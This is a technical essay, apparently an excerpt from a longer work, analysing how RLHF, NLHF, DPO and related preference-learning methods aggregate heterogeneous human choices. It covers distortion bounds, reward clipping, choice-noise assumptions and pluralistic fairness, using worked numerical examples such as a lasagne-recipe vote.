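### Why matching the data to the starting model helps

In the example with one user in a thousand, developers can fix the problem by changing either the comparison data or the starting model so that the two distributions match. If they draw the comparisons from the starting model, most are between a and b, and a gets the higher score. If they instead make the starting model give c as often as c appears in the data, it already gives c almost every time, and users are happy with that.

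Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a simpler method, maximises the Borda score, as Gölz and colleagues describe it. The proof of the Borda rule's upper bound also works within a KL limit if the allowed policy with the highest average Borda score wins at least half of its comparisons against answers drawn from μ. This is guaranteed when μ is the starting model, because the starting model is itself an allowed policy and scores exactly one half against itself. The bound of (L/ℓ_β)², or 5.50 when β is log 99, then holds for IPO at every KL limit.

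With a mismatch, that guarantee disappears. In the example with one user in a thousand, the starting model has an average Borda score of only 0.0008, so we learn almost nothing about IPO's policy from knowing that it scores at least that much.

The argument doesn't carry over to RLHF, because RLHF maximises fitted scores, which put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores but space them differently. In the example, the Borda scores of a and b differ by 0.0004, less than a thousandth of the distance from b to c. Their fitted scores differ by 0.52, about a thirteenth of the fitted distance from b to c. If the starting probability of c is 10^(−40), IPO would give answer a 48% of the time and answer b 51%, whereas RLHF gives answer b 99.8% of the time. Gölz and colleagues say a major technical difficulty in bounding RLHF's loss is that the sizes of the scores matter as well as their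 order.

### What clipping does

Clipping a reward normally replaces any score outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose, in the same example, that a developer raises every score more than 5 below the top one to exactly 5 below it. Answers a and b now have the same score, so RLHF doesn't shift probability from one to the other. With the starting probability of c at 10^(−40), users get an average utility of 0.058 instead of 0.0014, and the ratio falls from 73 to 1.7.

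Clipping scores at 8 below the top would change nothing here, because a is only 7.38 below. Clipping also loses information, since the tighter range would have made a and b equal even if the scores had correctly put a above b.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies a different kind of clipping, which caps the log ratio inside the KL penalty. It finds that this clipping makes estimates from samples more stable but can leave an error that remains even with unlimited data, because training then optimises a slightly different objective.

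Clipping doesn't prevent the loss in Theorem 9 either. With β at 10, the fitted scores stay within a range of about 4 however long the chain is, so clipping at 5 wouldn't change them. B is also small, at most log 2, because each answer appears in the comparisons about as often as the starting model gives it, except the two ends of the chain, which appear half as often. A bound based on B therefore can't hold in general when developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly. They need to draw the answers independently, as well as from the right distribution.

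### How large is B in practice?

In the standard pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers use the fine-tuned model that also serves as π_ref to generate the answers to be compared. If they sample both answers from it without altering its probabilities, B is zero.

However, small changes to the sampling can add up. Developers often sample at a lower temperature (unrelated to β), which makes likely tokens even likelier. At a temperature of 0.7, a token that would have an 80% chance against a single alternative has an 88% chance instead. If this happens at each of 200 tokens, the whole answer becomes more than 100 million times as likely, and B is about 19.

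That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch that matters. If every user values two wordings equally, the wordings have the same win rates and the same fitted scores, and RLHF treats them as one answer. The relevant ratio is therefore the one for the whole group of equivalent wordings. For example, a lower temperature might make one polite refusal vastly more likely than another while hardly changing how often the model refuses. Measuring B for these groups requires knowing which answers users regard as equivalent.

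Fresh comparisons can also come from a model other than the reference policy. Developers who train in several rounds may collect comparisons from the latest version while still measuring divergence from the original. If training has already made a kind of answer 50 times as likely, B is at least log 50, or about 3.9. Developers can remove this mismatch by making the latest version the new reference policy, but the limit on divergence then no longer controls how far the model moves from the original.

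Reused data are the harder case because a public dataset may contain answers, written by people or by older models, that the model in training might hardly ever produce. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. This makes the model more likely to give answers like those in the data, but it leaves out the rejected answers, which μ also includes.

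Prompts can also differ between the comparison data and later training. B covers only the answers to a single prompt, because the analysis considers one prompt at a time. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* separates errors due to prompts from errors due to answers, with one coefficient that depends only on how the prompts differ between the two stages.

### What remains of the gap between RLHF and NLHF

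When developers collect fresh, independently drawn comparisons from the starting model, the distortion of clipped RLHF grows at the same rate in β as that of NLHF. The reply therefore removes the strongest argument against RLHF, at least for these developers. Collecting such data may well be easier than training a language model to a Nash equilibrium.

NLHF still has a better constant factor. Its distortion is exactly L/ℓ_β, or 2.34 when β is log 99. Oko and colleagues give only a growth rate for RLHF's distortion, so its constant factor could be larger. For RLHF without clipping, the lower bound of 3.15 from the case with no KL limit still applies when μ and π_ref are identical, because a loose enough limit allows every policy.

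The gap is wider for developers who reuse data, because RLHF's worst case then grows with B, while NLHF's doesn't depend on μ. Brodkey and colleagues make use of the freedom to change μ in their active training method, which updates it in every round as the policy changes.

### Does the reply cover DPO?

DPO and RLHF return the same policy only if RLHF uses the fitted scores unchanged, so Oko and colleagues' guarantee for clipped RLHF doesn't automatically apply to DPO when clipping alters a score. In the example with one user in a thousand and a starting probability of 10^(−40) for c, DPO with a penalty λ of 0.083 gives users the same loss as unclipped RLHF, a factor of 73. If all the scores lie within the clipping range, clipping changes nothing and the guarantee also applies to DPO.

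Clipping DPO's implicit score, λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), would limit how much training can change each answer's probability, but the developer would first have to decide where the range starts, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. The width of the range is also hard to set. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the data can't separate λ from the scale of the noise in people's choices without a fixed convention for the size of rewards. A cap of 5 could therefore be strict in one training run and have no effect in another.

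The lack of a cap also causes problems when data are limited, because if an answer wins every comparison in the dataset, the best-fitting gap between its score and the others' is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit scores do tend towards infinite size in practice, sometimes driving even the preferred answers' probabilities to zero. The paper's remedy is to fit an explicit reward model first, then train the language model until its implicit scores match the reward model's. With a flexible enough policy, clipping the reward model's scores before the second step would produce the same policy as clipped RLHF.

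## What do the guarantees assume about people and their choices?

NLHF's guarantee of 2.34 and the Borda rule's 5.50 assume that all users' choices follow the same logistic curve, on a single prompt for which developers have plenty of comparisons. The lower bounds still hold if real people vary more than this, because the populations used to prove them are still possible. Dropping an assumption can therefore make the worst case worse but not better.

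### Careless or indifferent?

Two users can both pick the better of two answers 91% of the time even though it is worth 0.5 more to one, whose β is 4.6, and 1 more to the other, whose β is 2.3. The probability of each choice depends only on the product of β and the utility gap, so no number of comparisons can distinguish these users. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even unlimited choice data therefore can't identify the population's average preference unless the developer knows β. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which is about personalising models, separates the two quantities by requiring the weights in its reward function to add up to 1, a convention that the data don't support over any other.

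Gölz and colleagues assume everyone has the same β. If β differs between people, this assumption treats careless choices as weak preferences. Suppose half of users choose carefully, with β at log 99, and value a short answer at 0.3 and a detailed one at 0. The other half are in a hurry, with β a quarter as large, and value the short answer at 0 and the detailed one at 0.8. The detailed answer has the higher average utility, 0.4 compared with 0.15, but the short one wins 54% of comparisons. If the hurried users chose as reliably as the others, the detailed answer would win 59%.

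NLHF keeps a guarantee when β varies, but a weaker one. Applying the linearisation lemma to each user's own curve, and then taking the worst slopes, gives a bound of

(β_max/4) / (σ(β_min) − 1/2),

where β_max and β_min are the highest and lowest values in the population. With β_max at log 99, the bound is 2.81 if the least reliable users have half that β, and 10.2 if they have a tenth of it. Some populations come arbitrarily close to these figures, namely those where the strong preferences all belong to the careless choosers.

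RLHF seems at first to favour careless choosers. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) study rewards that are linear in an answer's features, with normally distributed differences between the answers in each pair. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of users' preferences, with more weight on users whose choices are uncertain. But the weight multiplies a preference that already includes β, and the product still rises with β, though more and more slowly. (Aouad and colleagues conclude that RLHF ignores the most decisive users in the limit. By their own formula the weight falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of the preference, so these users' influence levels off instead of vanishing.)

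### Can anyone compare utilities between people?

Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's, and that adding up satisfaction across people therefore relies on a value judgement. John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of such sums in 1955, and Wojtowicz and colleagues use his theorem to justify their own. Under the theorem, if society's preferences over risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

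The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Doubling one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the sum unchanged, so the weights mean little until the scales can be compared. Using the same β for everyone makes them comparable by defining a unit of utility as the difference at which any person picks the option they prefer with a given probability, which developers can observe. Robbins could still have asked why people who choose consistently should count for more.

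Ranking answers by average utility requires only that differences in utility be comparable across people. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards (plus a constant) ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the choice data. A rule that helps the worst-off user, for instance, depends on how high each person's utilities are. Adding a constant to one person's utilities can change who is worst off without changing any choice.

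The guarantees also assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1. This caps how much anyone can care about which answer is chosen, but it doesn't stretch everyone's utilities over the same range, since a user may value every answer between 0.4 and 0.5. Aouad and colleagues give an example without a cap, in which 70% of users gain 1 from an option and the other 30% lose M. With β at 1, the option wins at least 51% of comparisons however large M is, so RLHF chooses it and the average loss can grow without limit.

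A developer could instead rescale each user's utilities to run from exactly 0 to 1. If one user values a at 1 and b at 0, while two others value a at 0 and b at 0.1, then a has the higher average before rescaling, 0.33 against 0.07. After rescaling, b is ahead by 0.67 to 0.33. Ge and colleagues make each voter's weights on an answer's features add up to 1, which they interpret as giving all voters equal influence. Equal influence may be fair, but the rescaled average no longer reflects who has more to gain.

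Using ratings requires the same kind of decision. Brodkey and colleagues report welfare figures for four coffees, assuming that one step on the rating scale is worth the same to everybody and that the lowest rating is worth nothing.

### Other noise curves

As Halpern and colleagues explain, the logistic curve corresponds to one particular distribution of random error in people's judgements, the Gumbel distribution. Other errors produce other curves. The proof for NLHF works for any curve F that treats the two answers symmetrically, with L/ℓ_β replaced by

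the largest value of (F(t) − 1/2)/t, divided by the smallest,

over all utility gaps t between 0 and 1. This ratio measures how far the curve departs from a straight line. Here it is for five curves, all of which make people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 exactly 99% of the time:

| Choice curve | NLHF's guarantee |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 |
| Normally distributed errors (probit) | 1.89 |
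| Logistic | 2.34 |
| Logistic, plus 1.5% of choices made at random | 3.00 |
| Cauchy-distributed errors (occasional huge misjudgements) | 20.7 |

A developer therefore can't work out the guarantee from a 1% error rate on the easiest comparisons. If some of those errors are slips of the mouse, people are more decisive on the other comparisons than the error rate suggests, and the true β is higher than log 99. With Cauchy errors, the curve rises steeply near zero and then slowly towards 1, so slight preferences get far too much weight.

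The opposite problem arises if people can't notice small differences. If they choose at random whenever the gap is below 0.1, and everyone values one answer at 0.09 and all the others at 0, their comparisons don't reveal which answer is better. The ratio can then grow without limit as the number of answers increases. The absolute loss is at most 0.09, so users lose little even when the ratio is very large.

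As β increases, the logistic curve approaches a step, and a gap in value of 0.001 eventually moves choices as much as a gap of 1. If 51% of users value b at 0.001 and a at 0, and the other 49% value a at 1 and b at 0, then b wins a noiseless vote although a's average value is 961 times b's. This is why the factor L/ℓ_β grows without limit. Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion with noiseless choices, but warn that the low values they found don't validate any finite bound.

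Noisier choices can therefore help RLHF and DPO choose well when data are plentiful. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5. With β at 1 and the answers sampled equally often, DPO ranks the first answer above the second. If people choose more noisily, with β at 0.5, DPO ranks the second answer highest.

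Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems remove the noise in raters' choices by taking a majority vote and training only on the winning label. A 51% win then counts the same as a 99% win, and reward fitting follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. The Copeland winner either beats the best answer or beats some other answer that does. With exact majorities and no KL limit, this still gives a guarantee of (L/ℓ_β)², or 5.50.

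*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists preference cycles and disagreement between annotators as violations of the Bradley–Terry model. Both are evidence that no single model fits the whole population, but Gölz and colleagues don't assume one does. Shirali and colleagues prove that one Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of different Bradley–Terry choosers, so a bad fit to pooled data is only weak evidence that the logistic curve doesn't fit individual raters.

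Psychology offers some indirect support for the logistic curve. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. Ignoring response times, the model's choice probabilities follow the logistic curve. Echenique and colleagues call this the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers have applied it to choices about food, money and advertisements. Comparing two long answers about tax law is a different kind of task, and people's errors may not follow the same curve there.

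### One prompt at a time

The theorems treat each prompt separately, but real data are too sparse for that. According to Halpern and colleagues, a learned preference model has to generalise from the answers people judged to new answers, from the collected prompts to new prompts, and from the raters to a wider population.

A mistake in the second step can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose a preference model can't distinguish two kinds of prompt. On one kind, everyone values a detailed answer at 0.8 and a short one at 0.2, and on the other kind the values are reversed. The model predicts an even split on both kinds, although the better answer wins 94% of comparisons on each when β is log 99. A policy trained on these predictions may give both answers equally often, for an average utility of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

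NLHF's guarantee would hold again if we treated all the prompts as one large prompt and each person-prompt pair as a separate user. But the benchmark would then be the best policy that also treats all the prompts the same. That policy gets 0.5 too, so the measured distortion would be 1, the best possible value, and wouldn't reflect the loss from confusing the prompts.

The assumption about the KL limit matters less. If developers limit the average divergence over all prompts instead of the divergence on each one, the set of allowed policies is still convex, so NLHF's proof still holds. The guarantee then applies to average utility over all prompts, so users could do badly on some of them.

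### Raters and users

The population in the theorems is the people who supply the comparisons. In the worst case for two-way comparisons, 2.3% of them value answer a at 1 and the rest value every other answer at 0.01. If the first group is half as common among raters as among users, it makes up 4.6% of users. Answer a is then 4.8 times as good for users as any alternative, although the raters still split 50-50 on every comparison. Developers who know which groups are underrepresented can reweight the comparisons, but more data from the same pool of raters won't help.

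The theorems also treat choices as noisy evidence of how good an answer is for the person choosing. But a rater may pick the answer that sounds more confident, or code that looks right but doesn't run. NLHF's guarantee then applies to how good the answers seem. If how good each policy seems on average is within 0.1 of its true average utility, the guaranteed utility falls by up to 0.14 when β is log 99. On a prompt where the best policy is worth 0.4, that could lower the guarantee from 0.17 to 0.03.

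RLHF and DPO learn from the same impressions, so this isn't a reason to prefer them. Shirali and colleagues recommend treating a trained policy as a practical tool, not as a representation of people's collective interests.

### Assuming more about tastes

Assuming more structure in voters' utilities can make up for some of the missing information. In Ge and colleagues' linear model, each answer has a score on each of d features, each voter puts a weight on each feature, and the voter's utility for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores. All scores and weights are non-negative, and each answer's scores add up to 1, as do each voter's weights.

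One of their rules shows why the number of answers no longer matters. It shortlists the answer with the highest score on each feature, then holds a plurality vote on the shortlist. Every voter has a weight of at least 1/d on some feature. The guarantee also assumes that each voter's weights are a mixture of the answers' scores, so some answer must score at least 1/d on that feature. For each voter, the shortlist therefore contains an answer with utility of at least 1/d². The shortlist has at most d answers, so the winner gets at least 1/d of the votes. Its average utility is then at least 1/d³, and distortion is at most of order d³. Adding copies of an answer doesn't change this bound.

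| What the rule knows and does | Distortion with d features |
|---|---|
| Knows the answers' features, picks one winner | between order d² and order d³ |
| Knows the answers' features, picks at random | order √d |
| Doesn't know the features, picks at random | at most order d |

These results assume that people rank options accurately, without noise. Their advantage is that they hold even as β goes to infinity. They aren't attractive if choices are noisy, because √d is already 10 with 100 features. Adding features makes linearity more believable but weakens the bound. Assuming linear utilities doesn't remove the limit for noisy choices either, since Echenique and colleagues point out that linear utilities with enough features can reproduce the population that produces that limit.

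A more powerful assumption is that, for any two answers, people's utility gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap. Aouad and colleagues prove that the answer with the higher average utility then wins more than half of the comparisons. Without a KL limit, NLHF would therefore pick the answer with the highest average utility, but RLHF can still rank answers in the wrong order because it depends on the sizes of the win rates. To fix this, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which fits a reward that predicts the winner of as many comparisons as possible, ignoring how confident each prediction is. The result still holds when people differ in β, as long as their reliability is unrelated to their tastes.

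In a test on simulated people modelled on real users, without symmetry imposed, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences to 8%, from 12% under standard RLHF. But the symmetry assumption rules out the lopsided populations behind the lower bound, which are the cases that make the guarantee necessary.

### Asking people for more

With two choices from the same person, a developer can begin to measure disagreement. If a pair of answers splits evenly because everyone is indifferent, a quarter of people will pick the first answer twice. If it splits evenly because two camps feel strongly, nearly half will. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Their formula approximates the win rate as

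σ(ḡ) + ½ σ″(ḡ) · V,

where ḡ is the average gap (with β included), V is the variance of the gaps across users and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. In a simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise near the middle, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

However, the correction is weak where it matters most. In the population where 2.3% of people have strong preferences, the first term alone predicts that a wins 51.5% of comparisons, but the true rate is 50%. The second term removes only about an eighth of that error, because the approximation is inaccurate when a few gaps are very large.

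An exact method is possible when every type of user labels each comparison. On the logistic curve, the odds of choosing x over y are e raised to the gap, and the odds of independent choices multiply. Suppose three types have gaps of 2, −1 and 0.5, with β included. When all three agree, the odds that they chose x are e^1.5, where the exponent is three times the average gap. Shirali and colleagues therefore train DPO only on unanimous comparisons, which discards 82% of the data in this example and would discard 99.8% with ten nearly indifferent types. They prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss function of this direct kind must discard the disagreements.

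They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on simulated preferences for long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the method's main drawback, which is that it discards labels when raters disagree. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids discarding labels, but developers have to know each rater's type and train and store every model.

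A developer who doesn't know the types can ask each person about the same pair several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* proves that if the closest two options differ by Δ in average utility, about log(1/Δ) repeats per person are necessary and sufficient to rank them all. One of its methods scores a person who picks x in W out of d repeats as

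(H_W − H_(d−W))/β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

Averaged over the noise, this estimate equals the first d terms of an infinite series for the person's true utility gap. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows. Another method randomises the number of repeats and, in simulations, needed an average of only 1 to 2.24 repeats per person.

In the population with 2.3% strong preferences, three repeats per person are enough to give *a* the higher expected score, but the difference is so small that detecting it reliably would take more than a million people. The proof also requires a known β and independent noise in each repeat, but someone who sees the same two answers three times in a row will probably remember what they chose.

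Developers could also ask how strongly people prefer an answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns from the relative strength of preferences, but this information still determines utilities only up to a constant. If people compare items only within separate domains, the method can't be used to compare utilities across those domains.

Response times are easier to collect, because a website can record them without asking users anything. In the drift-diffusion model, a strong preference makes evidence accumulate faster, so a quick choice indicates a large difference in utility between the options. Echenique and colleagues combine each choice with its response time to estimate the average difference, even if every person chooses only once. With linear utilities and unlimited data, distortion falls to 1.

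Their test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Using response times raised cosine similarity to the target, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, only slightly, from 0.993–0.994 to about 0.998. The target was an average of preferences fitted to each participant's choices, so the test couldn't show whether participants' β differed.

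The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which amounts to a common β. With many timed choices from each person, a developer could estimate individual thresholds, but the model also assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. Doubling a person's noise, threshold and utility gap would leave their choices and response times unchanged. Comparing one person's utility with another's therefore still requires an assumption that the data can't test, even though response times can distinguish caution from indifference.

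## What does a good average leave out when users disagree?

Suppose 51% of the people who ask a model for a lasagne recipe want a meat one and 49% want a vegetarian one. Everyone values the recipe they want at 1 and the other at 0, so the average utility is 0.51 for the meat recipe and 0.49 for the vegetarian one. With β at log 99, the meat recipe wins 51% of comparisons, so NLHF without a KL limit always gives it. No policy has a higher average utility, so the ratio that distortion measures is exactly 1, even though 49% of users get a recipe they value at 0.

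RLHF without a limit does the same. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a near-tie like this one to criticise both methods. The output doesn't represent the population, and if a few people change their minds, the model switches from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

A KL penalty weakens this effect. If the starting model gives each recipe half the time, RLHF gives the meat recipe 51% of the time when the penalty weight λ is 1, 60% when it is 0.1 and 98% when it is 0.01. How often vegetarians get their recipe therefore depends on a setting that developers may have chosen for other reasons. When stronger optimisation narrows the output like this, Halpern and colleagues call it "preference collapse".

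Now suppose the meat eaters care less, and value the meat recipe at only 0.2. They choose it 71% of the time, while vegetarians choose theirs 99% of the time, so the vegetarian recipe wins 63% of comparisons. Both methods now give the vegetarian recipe every time. This again maximises average utility, which is 0.49 for the vegetarian recipe and 0.10 for the meat one, but now the meat eaters, who are 51% of users, get nothing.

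The majority would have won a noiseless vote, so noisy choices help minorities with strong preferences, though less than choosing by average utility would. At these values, the vegetarian recipe has the higher average utility once vegetarians make up 17% of users, but it doesn't win most comparisons until they make up 30%.

### Is high average utility a minimal requirement?

Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values and preferences. The lasagne example shows why it isn't sufficient, but it's harder to tell whether it's necessary.

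One argument for judging policies by average welfare is that any change that helps some users and harms none raises the average, so no such change is possible once a policy has the highest average. Another is that RLHF's worst failures don't help the worst-off users. In the earlier example, RLHF gives one user in a thousand an answer worth 1 and everyone else an answer worth nothing, while a mixture of the two common answers would give everybody about 0.09. RLHF therefore does badly both on average and for the worst-off users, which makes it a poor starting point for serving people who disagree.

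But some people reject the requirement itself on moral grounds. Suppose that 99% of users value the meat recipe at 1 and the vegetarian one at 0, while the other 1% value the vegetarian recipe at 0.1 and the meat one at 0. Someone who cares only about the worst-off group would give the meat recipe about 9% of the time, because that gives both groups the same expected value, about 0.09. The best possible average is 0.99, about 11 times as high. A strict egalitarian would deliberately accept this loss, even though it is bigger than any the Borda rule can cause at log 99.

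A rights-based view rejects the requirement for a different reason. If a thousand people ask for a singer's home address, giving it to them may raise average utility among users. The average leaves the singer out if she isn't a user, and even if she is, many small gains could outweigh her loss. On this view, the model must refuse whatever the average is.

Developers can build in such a right by ruling out the forbidden answers before training. The remaining policies still form a convex set, so NLHF keeps its guarantee relative to the best of them. Someone who believes in rights can still want a high average among the permitted answers. A strict egalitarian can't, so it is too strong to say that a high average is necessary in general. It is necessary for people who count everyone's welfare and accept trading one person's gains against another's losses.

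### What the rival goals would give

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to raise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest. To learn each group's rewards, it first alternates between estimating which group each comparison came from and fitting a separate reward model to each group.

Proportional fairness is a compromise between this goal and the average. It maximises the average logarithm of users' utilities, which is the same as maximising the product of those utilities. Economists call this product "Nash welfare", but NLHF doesn't maximise it. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a proportionally fair policy never leaves a group with zero utility if another policy would give every group some. Gölz and colleagues suggest a distortion measure for proportional fairness, developed by Soroush Ebadian and others, as one way to extend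 their work beyond averages.

Here is what the three goals give in the lasagne example, first with both groups valuing their recipe at 1, then with the meat eaters valuing theirs at 0.2:

| Goal | Meat recipe given (values 1 and 1) | Utility for meat eaters / vegetarians | Meat recipe given (values 0.2 and 1) | Utility for meat eaters / vegetarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1 / 0 | 0% | 0 / 1 |
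| Best for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.5 / 0.5 | 83% | 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Proportional fairness | 51% | 0.51 / 0.49 | 51% | 0.10 / 0.49 |

When both groups care equally, either of the fairer goals lowers average utility by only about 0.01. When the meat eaters care less, helping the worst-off group lowers the average from 0.49 to 0.17. Proportional fairness gives the same policy in both cases, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change which policy maximises the product of utilities. This avoids comparing units of utility between people, but it also means the policy doesn't reflect how little the meat eaters care.

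Chakraborty and colleagues support their approach with an impossibility theorem, which gives a lower bound on how much worse RLHF with a single reward does for a group than a model trained for that group alone. The bound is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. But any single policy falls short in this way when people disagree. In the lasagne example, the policy that is best for the worst-off group gives everyone half of what a tailored model would. The theorem is therefore a reason not to expect one policy to satisfy everyone, but it doesn't by itself justify one way of sharing the shortfall over another.

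In their experiment with film reviews, the minority lost out under RLHF. The majority wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted concise text and didn't care about sentiment. RLHF with one reward produced very positive text but ignored conciseness, even though a text could have satisfied both groups.

### Fairness needs information that comparisons lack

Suppose the meat eaters in the mild version of the lasagne example value the meat recipe at 1 and the vegetarian one at 0.8, instead of 0.2 and 0. The gap is still 0.2, so they make exactly the same choices. Always giving the vegetarian recipe still produces the highest average. But the policy that is best for the worst-off group now gives the meat recipe 17% of the time instead of 83%. Even with unlimited comparisons, a developer couldn't tell whether to train the 17% policy or the 83% one.

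Even with a fixed zero point, one comparison per person can't always reveal which answer is fairer. Halpern and colleagues consider two answers with the same average, one worth 2 to everybody and the other worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Nash welfare favours the first, fairer answer, but comparisons split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent.

The worst-off users can lose a lot even when average utility is as high as possible. Suppose there are ten answers: a compromise worth 0.5 to everybody, and nine others that are each worth 1 to a random half of users and 0 to the rest. All win rates are 50%, so a method that uses one comparison per person can't identify the compromise. The compromise could therefore be an answer the method gives at most 10% of the time. About one user in 512 values none of the other nine answers, and would then have an expected utility of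 at most 0.05, while always giving the compromise would guarantee 0.5. With more answers the gap widens, but every policy still has the same average utility.

### Three forms of pluralism

The policies in the table divide probability among possible responses. A model that chooses between two recipes with equal probability still gives half its users one they don't want. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism, two of which can avoid this problem.

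An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For lasagne, the model would give both recipes. Suppose a reply with both is worth 0.6 to everyone. Its average utility is higher than that of either recipe alone. With β at log 99, it wins 53% of comparisons against the meat recipe and 55% against the vegetarian one, so NLHF would choose it. If people chose without noise, it would lose to the meat recipe by 49% to 51%, and NLHF would choose the meat recipe, which is worth nothing to the vegetarians.

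Maximising the average therefore leads to Overton pluralism only if users like the combined reply enough. If they valued it at 0.4, the meat recipe would have the higher average. Showing users views they wouldn't have chosen needs a justification other than their utility. Sorensen and colleagues' justification is that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. They also warn that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and that a poor choice can create false balance.

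A steerably pluralistic model reflects a given perspective when asked to. A user who mentions being vegetarian gets the vegetarian recipe, and if all users say what they want, each gets a utility of 1. The distortion results don't cover this case because they assume one policy that answers all users alike. Sorensen and colleagues note that developers still have to decide which perspectives to allow, and that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes.

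A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If people's own answers matched their tastes, it would give the meat recipe 51% of the time, the same as under proportional fairness. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this kind of model for simulating a population, such as when piloting a survey. It is less well suited to recommending recipes, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

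They also mention that critics have characterised RLHF as "preference-based utilitarianism", though the distortion results make it an unreliable version of that.

How alignment training appears to affect pluralism depends on which form researchers measure. Sorensen and colleagues report initial findings that standard alignment methods reduce distributional pluralism. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing unhelpful content and combining several of the base model's answers into one longer response. A model that used to give one of two recipes at random and now gives both would look less diverse across repeated samples, although each reply would cover more users. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that claims about each of the three forms need separate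 evidence. A model that changes its answer when told to take a perspective may still represent that perspective badly.

Developers can also train directly for Overton pluralism. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with models of particular communities and needed another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses RLHF to train a single small model to cover several perspectives. RLHF can therefore serve pluralism if it rewards the model for covering several perspectives.

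### Offering a choice of replies

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) keep a single policy but let each user choose from k replies. This barely helps NLHF in the lasagne example, because the policy would offer the meat recipe k times. Cai and Zheng prove that for every k there are populations where sampling k replies from the NLHF policy can't guarantee a win rate meaningfully above one half.

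The alternative is a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one answer, a random user picks a favourite, and the player who submitted it wins. If everyone plays the same equilibrium policy, each wins 1/(k + 1) of the time, and nobody can do better by switching. The other k players' answers therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any single rival answer, which is two thirds for k = 2 and 90% for k = 9. No method can guarantee more, because if every ranking of the answers is equally common, any k different answers win against another answer with exactly this probability.

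When the model gives two replies to the lasagne request, and if we ignore noise and split ties equally, the equilibrium policy makes each reply the meat recipe 53% of the time. About 78% of meat eaters and 72% of vegetarians then get the recipe they want. A model that always offered one of each would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng prefer independent samples because they fit existing training methods and a model can generate them in parallel, but here they leave about a quarter of users without the recipe they want. Their guarantee concerns win rates, so it doesn't measure how much those users lose.

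### What axioms favour or count against NLHF?

Social choice theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a fair rule should have. NLHF without a KL limit meets some of these axioms. It is unaffected by exact duplicate answers, and if one answer beats every other by majority, it always gives that answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count majority rule among the major democratic properties that RLHF violates.

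In the lasagne example, though, majority rule leaves 49% of users with nothing. Majority rule makes sense for an election that must produce one winner, but a model answers each request separately and could vary its answers. The Borda rule behind RLHF can serve a minority better. In the earlier vote on colours, it chose red, which everyone ranked first or second, while the maximal lottery chose blue, which two voters in five ranked last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism of the Borda rule is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

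NLHF's pessimism doesn't protect minorities either. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* describes NLHF as intrinsically more pessimistic than reward-based methods, because it optimizes against an adversarial opponent, and questions whether this is always the right objective. NLHF optimizes for the worst case over rival policies, whereas MaxMin-RLHF optimizes for the worst-off group of users. Under NLHF, the safest policy against every rival is to give the meat recipe every time.

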